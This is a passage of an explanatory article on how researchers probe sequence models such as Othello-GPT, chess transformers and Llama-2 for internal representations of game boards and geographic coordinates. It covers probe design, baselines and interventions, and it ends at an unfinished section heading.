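# How sequence models represent mazes, game boards and maps, and how to test whether they use them

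## What it means for a sequence model to track a board or a place

A sequence model is a neural network that takes a list of symbols and estimates what comes next. Language models do this with text, but the same kind of network can learn from the moves of a board game, the steps of a path through a maze or the turns of a taxi through a city. The network never receives the board, maze or map itself. Since about 2021, researchers have trained small networks on such sequences to find out whether a network that predicts well has built some internal record of the space, and whether its predictions depend on that record. They use these sequences because they know the underlying space exactly and can compare it, square by square or street by street, with the numbers inside the network.

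Such a record would have to hold the *state*, which is the set of facts about the space at a given moment that determine what can happen next. In a board game, the state is the contents of every square and whose turn it is. For a taxi, it is the current intersection.

### Othello as a list of moves

Much of this work uses the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello games.

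Two players, Black and White, play on a board of eight by eight squares. Rows are labelled A to H from top to bottom, and columns are numbered 1 to 8. The game starts with four discs in the centre, Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player moves by placing a disc on an empty square, and the new disc must flank at least one enemy disc. Enemy discs are flanked when they lie in an unbroken straight line (across, down or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All flanked discs flip to that colour. When neither player can move, the game ends and the player with more discs wins.

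Here is a game of three moves.

| Position | Black discs | White discs | Legal moves now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D4, E5 | D5, E4 | Black: C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| After Black C5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 | White: C4, C6, E6 |
| After White C6 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 | Black: C7, D6, E3, F4 |
| After Black D6 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 | White: C4, E6 |

For this game, Othello-GPT receives only the list C5, C6, D6. D5 is not in the list, but the disc on that square has changed colour with every move. Its colour also affects which moves are legal next. With D5 Black, White has two legal moves. If D5 were White and everything else stayed the same, White could also play B5, D3, D7 and F5. The input does not show the board, but a short program can recover every square from it by setting up the four starting discs and replaying the moves.

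### From tokens to a prediction

Othello-GPT is a *transformer*, the architecture behind today's large language models. It has 60 input symbols, called *tokens*, one for each square except the four central ones, where players never place a disc. It is trained on *next-token prediction*. After each move, the network outputs a score for each token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the move that came next. The training data doesn't include the rules, only games in which every move is legal.

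Inside the network each token first becomes a vector, in this case a list of 512 numbers, which also encodes the token's place in the sequence. The vector then passes through eight *layers*, and each layer has two kinds of component. *Attention heads*, of which Othello-GPT has eight per layer, assign weights to the current and earlier positions in the sequence and bring a weighted mix of information from them to the current position. They are the only route by which anything about the move C5 can reach the position of the move D6. After them comes an *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately, with a nonlinear step between two matrix multiplications. Neither component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that at any position

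vector after a layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block.

Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*, and its value at one layer for one position is an *activation*. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory that the heads read from and write to. At the third move of the example, the stream starts as a vector that encodes "D6, third in the sequence". Eight layers later, it should be a vector that a final matrix converts into high scores for C4 and E6.

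A common working assumption is that each fact, or *feature*, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. To read "D5 is Black", one takes the dot product of the activation with that fact's direction, and to change the fact, one adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction. Directions at right angles do not interfere with one another, and a space of 512 dimensions has room for 512 of them. An Othello board needs at most 192 features (64 squares, each empty, black or white), so a vector of 512 numbers could hold them all.

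A city is harder to represent because it can have more locations than the model has dimensions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan and found directions for 4,516 intersections in a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. 90% of the variation among those directions lay in only 244 dimensions. Packing features this tightly is called *superposition*, and it causes interference. The average angle between an intersection's direction and the nearest other direction was about 48 degrees. At that angle, an activation pointing exactly along one direction also gives a reading about two-thirds as strong along the other.

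### Surface statistics or a state

A network could predict legal moves by working out the state of the board, or it could rely on what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics". These are a long list of correlations among moves that does not reflect the process behind them. For example, one square often follows another, and squares next to recent moves are usually playable. The difference matters because correlations that hold in the training games may fail on games of another kind.

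The first evidence came from chess. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 games written in a notation that gives each move as a starting square and an ending square. This notation makes it possible to test whether the network tracks the board. Given the moves so far and then the token f1 (column f, row 1), the network predicts where the piece on f1 will go. If that piece is a bishop and the network predicts g1, it has apparently failed to track the type of piece, because bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2 when the bishop's own side has a piece there, it has apparently failed to track the blocking piece.

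On 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into unseen games, the network's top prediction was a legal destination 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece that actually moved next, and 91.9% when it named another movable piece. Toshniwal and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of any sensible move for those other pieces, so some of the higher score probably reflects familiarity with how people play rather than knowledge of the board. With 15,000 training games instead of 200,000, the higher score fell to 74.0%.

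A further test measured whether the network could locate a piece on the current board. Given the letter for a piece, such as a knight, it had to name a square holding that piece, and it did so in 99.6% to 100% of cases. But for this test Toshniwal and colleagues had to insert piece letters before some of the moves in the training games (about 15% of them for the largest training set). Because these letters gave the network hints about the board, the near-perfect score is weaker evidence of what a network can learn from move lists alone.

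All of this evidence came from the network's outputs. Li and colleagues also looked inside the network, using Othello, a simpler game that still has far too many possible games to memorise. They trained one version of Othello-GPT on about 140,000 championship games, split between training and validation, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

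To test whether the network had just stored the games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and trained again. The error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences that were not in the training data, so stored transcripts cannot explain the result. The network could still be using shortcuts that carry over to new sequences, and the boards themselves are not necessarily new, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. In the example above, C5, C6, D6 opens with the forbidden move, but D6, C6, C5 leads to exactly the same board and would have stayed in the training set. Li and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to read the board from the activations, and then altered the activations to see whether the predicted moves changed.

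### Four claims that often run together

"The network tracks the board" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

Tracking a board or a place can mean that its state is *decodable* from the network's activations. To test this, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a chosen fact, such as whether D5 is empty, black or white. They then score it on games it wasn't trained on. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Freeborn (2026) adds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that a probe that an investigator trains afterwards is not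 part of the network, so the network can't necessarily work out what the probe can.

It can also mean that *training put the state there*. Since the moves determine the board, even a network with random weights passes on some information about it, and some facts can be read directly from the input. For instance, whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the tokens, because it depends only on whether that square's token has occurred. Its colour is generally not a linear function of the tokens, because colour depends on the order of moves and on flips elsewhere. To test whether training contributed, one trains the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network, or on the raw input, and counts only accuracy beyond that baseline as evidence.

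A stronger claim is that the network *uses* the state. Testing this requires an *intervention*, a change to the activations while the network runs. In the three-move game, we could alter the activation so that D5 reads as white. If the network predicts from its record of the board, then B5, D3, D7 and F5 should become likely alongside C4 and E6. If the predictions don't change, the network has a record of the board but predicts from something else. The predictions must also change in the right way, because almost any large enough disturbance will change them somehow.

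Finally, the state may be *consistent* across all routes that lead to it. The move sequences C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 end in the same position with White to move, so a network that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. We can test this without looking inside the network by comparing its predictions after different routes to one state. If it was trained on random games, the probabilities should match, because the next move in those games depends only on the position. Human players have habits, so a network trained on championship games could reasonably favour different moves after different openings while still predicting the same set of legal moves.

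These properties can occur separately, so consistency does not imply the rest. A program that looked up every possible tic-tac-toe game in a table would be perfectly consistent, but would contain no board that a simple probe could find. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate map in their taxi network and showed by intervention that the network used it, yet the network still made an illegal turn on 8.5% of long test rides.

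### What counts as a "world model"

Papers on this subject often frame the question as whether a network has a "world model". Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, presents several definitions and notes that none is generally accepted. In machine learning, the term often implies that an agent can predict the results of its actions by simulating them. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), also by Millière and Buckner, adapts the idea to language models, defining a world model as an internal representation that lets the system produce language consistent with real-world knowledge and dynamics.

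That definition doesn't say how to recognise such a representation inside a network. For this, Millière and Buckner take three criteria from the philosophy of representation. The activation must carry information about the feature, it must influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it must be capable of being wrong. A probe tests only the first criterion. As an example of the third, suppose a network recorded D5 as white when it was really black, and then predicted the illegal move D3. That error would be evidence that the network was using the record.

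In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) define world models as homomorphic, meaning that the relations among the internal items preserve the relations among the things they stand for. They also require world models to affect behavior, or to be "behaviorally efficacious", as they later put it. On this view, an accurate representation that the network did not use would not be a world model.

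Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, take these requirements apart. Let *w* be a game in progress on a real board and let α be the act of writing down its moves. Call the layers up to some point in the network f₁ and the rest f₂, so that f₁ turns the list of moves into an activation *z* and f₂ turns *z* into predictions. Let φ₁ be the act of looking at the board and noting what is on each square. The activations contain a world model if there is a function g such that

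g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w),

at least to a good approximation. In words, reading the board off the activations gives the same answer as looking at the board. Both g and φ₁ must belong to a class of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction g could replay the whole game by itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the network.

Three further conditions keep out trivial cases:

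- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function of the raw input does the same job as g.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function of the output recovers it. A network trained to print the board would obviously have one inside. The legal moves C4 and E6, by contrast, narrow down the possible boards without listing the discs.
- It is *causal* if some function φ₂ of the decoded board predicts an aspect of the output, so that φ₂(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)), where h picks out that aspect. For Othello-GPT, h could pick out the moves with high probability, and φ₂ would then be the rules of Othello.

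The causal equation needs testing on activations that no real game produces, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend. On ordinary games, it might hold only because the probe and the network are both right. Interventions produce the activations needed for this test.

This definition is deliberately modest, covering the representation of a state but not the ability to simulate the effects of actions. It concerns only the inside of the network, so perfect predictions would not establish a world model, and the tic-tac-toe table does not meet the definition. Because the equations need to hold only approximately, a network can have a world model and still rely on rules of thumb for part of what it does, so "surface statistics or a state" may be a false choice.

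Philosophers have proposed similar conditions. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Nicholas Shea's account, which requires that a system's internal items correspond structurally to the world and that the system exploit this correspondence. A structural correspondence alone is easy to find. In Shea's example, neurons might differ slightly in colour, and with enough ingenuity one could match their shades to relations among objects in a room, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades.

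Williams splits exploitation into two questions. The first is whether the system's processing responds to the internal relations, and the second is whether its success at the task depends on how well those relations match the external ones. The second question is harder to answer for language models that learn from text alone. Their internal arrangement of colour words may match the arrangement of real colours only because the statistics of language do. If so, the network could be exploiting the match with language rather than the match with colour. Othello is an easier case because success means making a legal move, and the board position determines which moves are legal.

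The first question is harder to answer than it looks, even for games. Changing D5 from black to white shows that the network responds to its record of one square, but not that it responds to the relations between squares, such as which ones lie in a line. Beckmann and colleagues take their taxi network to satisfy both of Shea's conditions, but they acknowledge a similar gap. They could read latitude and longitude from the network's intersection features but did not show that the network uses that spatial layout.

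For experiments on boards and maps, a workable definition of a world model is an internal representation that preserves the structure of the domain and that the network uses to produce its output. Consistency across routes is a separate question, because a network can use a good map and still track its position on it incorrectly.

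## Training a probe to read a game board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's activations. Later studies of Othello and chess networks have mostly used the same procedure, but the choice of labels turned out to matter a great deal.

### From games to probes

A short program generates the correct answers for the probes by replaying each game and recording the contents of all 64 squares after every move.

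The researcher then runs the same moves through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed from here on, and saves the activation at every position after every layer. Othello-GPT takes at most 59 moves as input, so a full game yields 59 activations of 512 numbers at each of the eight layers. The researcher pairs the activation at the third move with the board after that move. This activation contains no information about later moves, because the attention heads use only the current and earlier positions.

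Each square has its own classifier at each layer, which takes an activation *x* and returns three probabilities, for empty, black and white. The linear version is

p = softmax(W*x*).

W is a matrix with three rows of 512 weights, one row for each answer. Multiplying a row by *x* gives a score for that answer. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Training adjusts W to raise the probability of the correct answer. Covering all 64 squares of the board takes 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 weights.

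The two-layer version is

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂*x*)).

Here W₂ computes several weighted sums, the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and W₁ turns the results into three scores. The ReLU lets the probe respond to combinations of facts that no single weighted sum can capture. Without it, the two matrices would multiply into a single matrix and the probe would be linear.

A high score from a nonlinear probe is harder to interpret, because the probe may be working out part of the board itself. A linear probe can do little computation of its own, so a high score is stronger evidence that the network represents the board.

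The researcher then scores the probes on held-out data. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of their pairs of activations and labels to training and 20% to validation. Splitting by pairs can put neighbouring positions from one game in both sets, and boards one move apart are mostly identical, so splitting by whole games is safer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested their probes on 1,000 held-out games. They had 3.5 million training games, but their linear probes converged after about 100,000 samples. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, used 100,000 sequences in total.

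Finally, the researcher repeats the whole exercise on a copy of the network with random weights, which serves as the baseline.

### What the first probes found

Li and colleagues fitted both kinds of probe at every layer. These are the lowest error rates they found:

| Network | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% (layer 1) | 25.4% (layer 2) |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% (layers 4 and 5) | 9.4% (layer 4) |
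| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% (layer 3) | 1.7% (layer 7) |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 53% of the time. A footnote in the paper gives 47% as the error rate of this guess, but 47% is its accuracy. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 percentage points, so random variation in fitting the probes does not explain the differences.

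A two-layer probe has an error rate of 25.4% on the network with random weights and 1.7% on the trained network, with the same labels and the same way of splitting the data. Neither the probe's power nor any overlap between training and validation games can explain this gap, since both would help the probe on either network.

Li and colleagues also sorted the squares by how many moves each had spent in its current state. Two-layer probes of moderate size were most accurate on squares that had changed some time ago, and less accurate on those that had changed very recently or very long ago.

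Training the network on random games improved the linear probes' best result by only about six percentage points over random weights. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form. This was hard to reconcile with the working assumption that networks store each fact along a direction.

### Why a linear probe scores about 75%

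To see what the linear probes were detecting, suppose a probe recognises every empty square and guesses the colour of each disc at random. After *n* moves without a pass, the board has 4 + *n* discs and 60 − *n* empty squares, which averages to 34 discs and 30 empty squares over the 59 positions that Othello-GPT reads. The probe would therefore get 30 + 17 = 47 of the 64 squares right on average, or 73.4%.

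Its error rate would then be 26.6%, almost exactly what Li and colleagues measured for the linear probe on random weights. That probe was probably reading little more than which squares had appeared in the list of moves, which even random weights pass on.

On trained networks, linear probes do only slightly better. Nanda and colleagues, using the network that Li and colleagues had released, found an accuracy of about 75% in most layers, or 48 of the 64 squares. If those include all 30 empty squares, the probe gets the colour right for 18 of the 34 discs, or 53%. By the same calculation, the 79.6% accuracy that Li and colleagues found means that their probe was right for only about 62% of the discs. The assumption about empty squares is reasonable, because Nanda and colleagues could tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy as early as the first layer, just after its attention heads.

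So a score of 75% sounds respectable but is compatible with almost no information about colour.

### Mine and theirs

*Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes how Nanda found the explanation while looking at individual neurons in the MLP blocks. Some fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd moves when one square was white and another was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. This makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), rather than whether it is black or white.

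The three-move game C5, C6, D6 shows how different these labels are. D5 starts white and changes colour with every move, but the player to move changes too, so D5 is always "theirs". D4 stays black, so it alternates between "mine" and "theirs".

To see why this defeats a linear probe, write the player to move as *t*, with +1 for Black and −1 for White, and the owner of a disc as *m*, with +1 for mine and −1 for theirs. The colour *c* is then the product of the two, with +1 for black and −1 for white:

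| To move (*t*) | Owner (*m*) | Colour (*c* = *t* × *m*) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) | D4 after C5, C6 |
| Black (+1) | theirs (−1) | white (−1) | D5 after C5, C6 |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) | E4 after C5, C6, D6 |
| White (−1) | theirs (−1) | black (+1) | D5 after C5, C6, D6 |

Suppose that the activation holds *t* and *m* along two directions. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form *at* + *bm* + *k*, and let it answer "black" when the score is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

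*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0.

Adding these gives *k* > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0,

and adding these gives *k* < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four. Logicians call this pattern "exclusive or", and it is the standard example of something that a linear classifier cannot learn.

A linear rule could still get three of the four cases right, but probe training minimizes a loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, that loss is lowest when *a* and *b* are both zero. The trained probe then gives black and white the same probability, which is the coin toss in the arithmetic above.

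A two-layer probe has no such difficulty. Two intermediate units are enough, because

ReLU(*t* + *m*) + ReLU(−*t* − *m*)

equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the two-layer probes of Li and colleagues had learned to do this. On that account, they read two linear facts from the network and multiplied them together themselves.

The proof doesn't rule out that a network also computes the colour and stores it along a separate direction. But if Othello-GPT did this, the linear probe would have found that direction and scored far above 75%.

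With the labels changed to mine, theirs and empty, a linear probe works almost perfectly. Nanda and colleagues reached 99.6%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer network on random games and compared the accuracy of linear probes with the two sets of labels:

| Layer | Black / white / empty | Mine / theirs / empty |
|---|---|---|
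| 1 | 75.7% | 90.8% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 94.8% |
| 3 | 75.7% | 97.1% |
| 4 | 75.7% | 98.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 99.1% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 99.5% |

The black-and-white column is flat across layers, while the other column improves with each layer, as one would expect if the network gradually built up its representation of the board.

Nanda moved the multiplication from the probe to the labels, since someone has to work out whose turn it is before labelling a disc "mine". This makes the probe's task easier, but the rules of the game give an independent reason to prefer these labels. A move is legal if it flanks the opponent's discs with the player's own, whichever colour that is, so a network that predicts moves for both players can apply a single rule to "mine" and "theirs" instead of separate rules for black and white.

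Nanda's first experiment also gives direct evidence that the network stores colour relative to the player to move. He trained one linear probe on positions with Black to move and another on positions with White to move, both with black-and-white labels. Each worked well on its own positions. The two probes found nearly opposite directions for "black", and each worked on the other player's positions once its answers were reversed. If the network stored absolute colour, the two directions should have been roughly the same.

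The episode was a real test of the linear view. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Nanda and colleagues conclude that labels that are natural for a person looking at the board, such as black and white, may not be natural for the network. They also point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what one decides to measure. A neuron that tracks the square of a distance represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be more useful for computing gravity.

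### How much the moves alone give away

The new labels need their own baseline, because the random-network figures from Li and colleagues are for black and white. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for a random network. Always answering "empty" would score higher, so this figure is little help in judging how much information random weights pass on. Their more useful baseline picks the most common content for each square at each point in the game and is right 61.8% of the time.

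Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, sets a stricter standard by measuring how well simple summaries of the moves predict the board, without using the network or simulating flips. Classifiers given only the square and the move number score 62%. Adding who placed a disc on the square and how long ago raises the score to about 80% with either set of labels. Any probe accuracy above 80% must therefore come from the effects of flips, or at least from something these summaries leave out.

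The linear black-and-white probe fails by this standard. Its accuracy in Garg's experiment is 74.5%, below the baseline that ignores flips. The linear mine-and-theirs probe scores 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg treats his probe accuracies as lower bounds because he used only 1,000 games, with eight positions from each, and split them by game. He acknowledges that a summary that approximated flips with a rule of thumb would raise the baseline, but the approximation would have to be very good to reach 98%.

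Hazineh and colleagues trained a series of much smaller networks on random games. Even a network with one layer and one attention head made legal predictions about 95% of the time. In their one-layer networks, a linear probe read the board with about 90% accuracy, much as it did after the first layer of deeper networks. This is well above Garg's baseline of 80%, so a single layer already captures some of the effects of flips. But when Hazineh and colleagues changed the board recorded in a one-layer network, its predictions did not change to match, whereas those of a four-layer network did. A network can evidently represent the board fairly accurately and still choose its moves on some other basis.

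Even in the full-sized network, Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. The network's predictions also get worse at this stage. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported doesn't reflect this because it counts only the top prediction. The two declines may have different causes, and the probes alone can't show whether one leads to the other.

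### Reading a chess board

Othello-GPT learned from random games generated by a program. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) asked whether the same thing happens with games played by people. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million games from the public database of the chess site Lichess, about 120 times as many human games as Li and colleagues had for Othello.

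The networks read the games as plain text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, so they had to learn the notation as well as the game. Their vocabulary has 32 characters, and their input can be up to 1,023 characters long. The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the 16-layer network 99.8%. The larger one also scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which Karvonen puts at a rating of roughly 1300. Stored games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games that the network played, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

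A chess probe classifies each square as blank or as one of six piece types in either colour, which makes 13 classes. Karvonen used 10,000 games to train one set of 64 linear probes for White's moves and a separate set for Black's, then tested them on another 10,000 games. The best accuracy was 99.6% for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. When the networks had random weights, the best accuracy was 74.7% and 75.0%, respectively.

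Separate probes avoid the problem with colour, because *t* is constant within each set and the colour then depends on *m* alone. For the same reason, we can't infer from the high score which labels the chess networks use internally. When it is always White's move, "white pawn" and "my pawn" are the same label, so a linear probe would succeed with either scheme. To decide between them, we would have to compare the directions found for the two players, as Nanda did for Othello, or train a single probe on all positions.

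The random-network score of about 75% is again misleadingly high, because at least half the squares on a chess board are always blank and many pieces spend much of the game on their starting squares. Karvonen also reports an F1 score for each type of piece, which combines the share of the probe's identifications that are correct with the share of actual pieces it finds. On random weights, blank squares have an F1 score of about 0.82, but bishops and knights score between 0.47 and 0.52. On the trained networks, every type of piece scores at least 0.97. The gap in piece scores is more convincing than the gap in overall accuracy because blank squares don't contribute to it.

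The labels still don't cover the full state of a chess game. Castling rights and the possibility of capturing en passant also affect which moves are legal, and neither is visible from the pieces on the board.

Accuracy peaks at layer 6 in the 8-layer network, while the 16-layer network takes until layer 12 to reach a similar, slightly higher accuracy. Karvonen had instead expected a network to work out the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Training rewards only the final prediction, so it may put little pressure on a network to work out the board before it is needed.

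When moves take up several tokens, researchers also have to decide where in the sequence to read the board. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) studies chess networks in which a move can consist of two tokens, and reads the board only at the token that completes a move. Its linear probes use absolute colours, as Li and colleagues' did. Such probes failed to recover the board in Othello-GPT even though the network represented it, so a low score on a network trained without regard to the probe would not show that the board is missing.

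### Structure among the directions

A linear probe for Othello learns a separate direction for each of 192 facts, each combining one of 64 squares with one of three contents. Nothing in the probe's design links its direction for "D5 is mine" to its directions for "D5 is empty" or "D6 is mine". In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) tested whether the directions in Othello-GPT reflect the structure these facts share.

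Their probe learns a vector **r** for each square and a vector **f** for each of the three contents. It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a matrix **B**, which holds the current board. The score for content *c* on square *s* is

**r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀.

The probe checks whether D5 is "mine" by multiplying **B** by the vector for D5 on one side and the vector for "mine" on the other. Unlike an ordinary linear probe, it must use the same vector for "mine" on all 64 squares and the same vector for D5 with all three contents.

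The constrained probe still reaches 99% accuracy when the square vectors have 52 numbers and the content vectors have two. It then has 56,582 weights, about 58% of the linear probe's 98,304. The content vectors need at least two numbers. In the trained probe, they vary along one axis that separates empty from occupied squares and another that separates mine from theirs.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a smaller probe could succeed just because the original 192 directions contain redundancy. They compressed the linear probe with a standard method that keeps only its most important dimensions and doesn't use the division into squares and contents. With the same number of weights as the smaller probe, the compressed probe reached only 85%, and it needed about one and a half times as many to reach 99%. The division into squares and contents therefore captures something more specific than redundancy.

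The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, although the probe receives no information about which squares are adjacent. For each square, Lee and colleagues found the squares with the most similar vectors, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar two squares' vectors are.

Some of this pattern could come from the games themselves, since neighbouring squares tend to fill up together. As a control, Lee and colleagues replaced Othello-GPT's activations with artificial ones. They assigned a random vector to each combination of square and content, then added up the vectors that applied to each board. A probe trained on these sums also read the board with 99% accuracy, but distance explained only 24% of the variation. When they filled the squares at random, so that the boards had no regularities,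 distance explained 3%. So the statistics of the boards account for part of the layout, and the rest seems to come from how Othello-GPT arranges its activations.

Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board as a combination of square vectors and content vectors. When they gave the square vectors 64 numbers instead of 52, the probe was large enough to reproduce the linear probe in another form, so its success was not evidence of shared structure. They also had to decide in advance to look for squares and contents. Their result shows that the linear directions can be factored this way, but not whether any part of the network uses the factors.

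## Reading latitude and longitude from a language model, and checking the probe

Unlike the game networks, large language models train on general text, which often mentions places but seldom gives their coordinates. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether such a model records where places are, and tried to extract a world map from it.

### A map from Llama-2

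Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The world set includes cities, natural features and buildings whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views over three years. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and saved the activation after every layer at the last token of the name, when the model has processed the whole name.

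Coordinates are continuous, so the probe is a regression instead of a classifier. Let A be a matrix with one row per place, containing that place's activation, and let Y contain the true latitudes and longitudes in two columns. The probe is a matrix W chosen so that AW comes close to Y. Ridge regression does this by minimising

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

which has the exact solution

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

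The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The strength of the penalty, λ, is chosen by cross-validation on the training places.

The score on unseen places is R², which equals one minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of guessing the average location every time. A perfect probe scores 1, a constant guess at the average scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. These are the scores at 60% of the model's depth:

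| Places | Llama-2-7B, linear | Llama-2-70B, linear | Llama-2-70B, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

A nonlinear probe with 256 intermediate units never scored more than about 0.02 higher than the linear one. A linear probe therefore worked with the obvious labels, latitude and longitude, unlike in Othello, where the obvious labels were black and white discs. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably.

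The probes were least accurate for New York, which Gurnee and Tegmark expected because most of its schools, churches and bridges are obscure. The largest model also improved most on the smaller ones there, and Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that larger models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities.

### How a probe can supply the map itself

Suppose a model records which country a place is in and nothing else about its location. Each country has its own direction in activation space, at right angles to the others, so the activations for Tokyo and Sapporo both contain the direction for Japan. The probe is trained on true latitudes, so it can learn to give the Japan direction a weight of 36, which is roughly Japan's average latitude, the Kenya direction a weight of 0 and the Argentina direction a weight of −35. It then puts both Tokyo and Sapporo at 36° north, which is right for Tokyo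 and seven degrees too far south for Sapporo. On a world map both dots still land on Japan and the picture looks convincing, even though the countries' positions came from the probe's training labels and not from the model.

An activation in Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers, which is more than enough to hold a feature for each of the world's roughly 200 countries. Gurnee and Tegmark raise the objection themselves, and they expect that language models do have such features.

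In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. In the world dataset, 96% of the variation in latitude and 97% of the variation in longitude lies between countries. A predictor that is given each place's true country and answers with the average coordinates of that country's training places scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both scores are higher than the 0.91 from Llama-2-70B, so a score of 0.91 is possible without any information about location beyond the country.

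Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the model stores a map or only a separate direction for each country. They trained probes with one whole country left out, then tested them on that country. If the model stored only country directions, the missing country's direction would not appear in the probe's training data, so the probe would give that direction no weight and place all of the country's cities near the world average.

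They scored this test by proximity error, the share of places whose predictions land closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing, from 0.12 to 0.19 for missing US states, and from 0.26 to 0.43, close to chance, for missing New York boroughs.

The probes tended to put a country left out of their training data in the right direction from the centre of the map, but at the wrong distance. The simplest explanation, that a probe only learns where each country is, therefore fails for the world map. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real spatial representation, because broader categories could produce the same result. If the model recorded Chile as Spanish-speaking and South American, the probe could place it near Peru and Argentina without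 being trained on any Chilean cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark also shrank the probe to a hundredth or a thousandth of its weights by projecting the activations onto their few largest principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Recovering the *order* of places from north to south or west to east took far fewer components than recovering their exact coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark infer that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe needs the extra weights to convert them into degrees. But a few categories for world regions could also put places in roughly the right order.

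### What word statistics already contain

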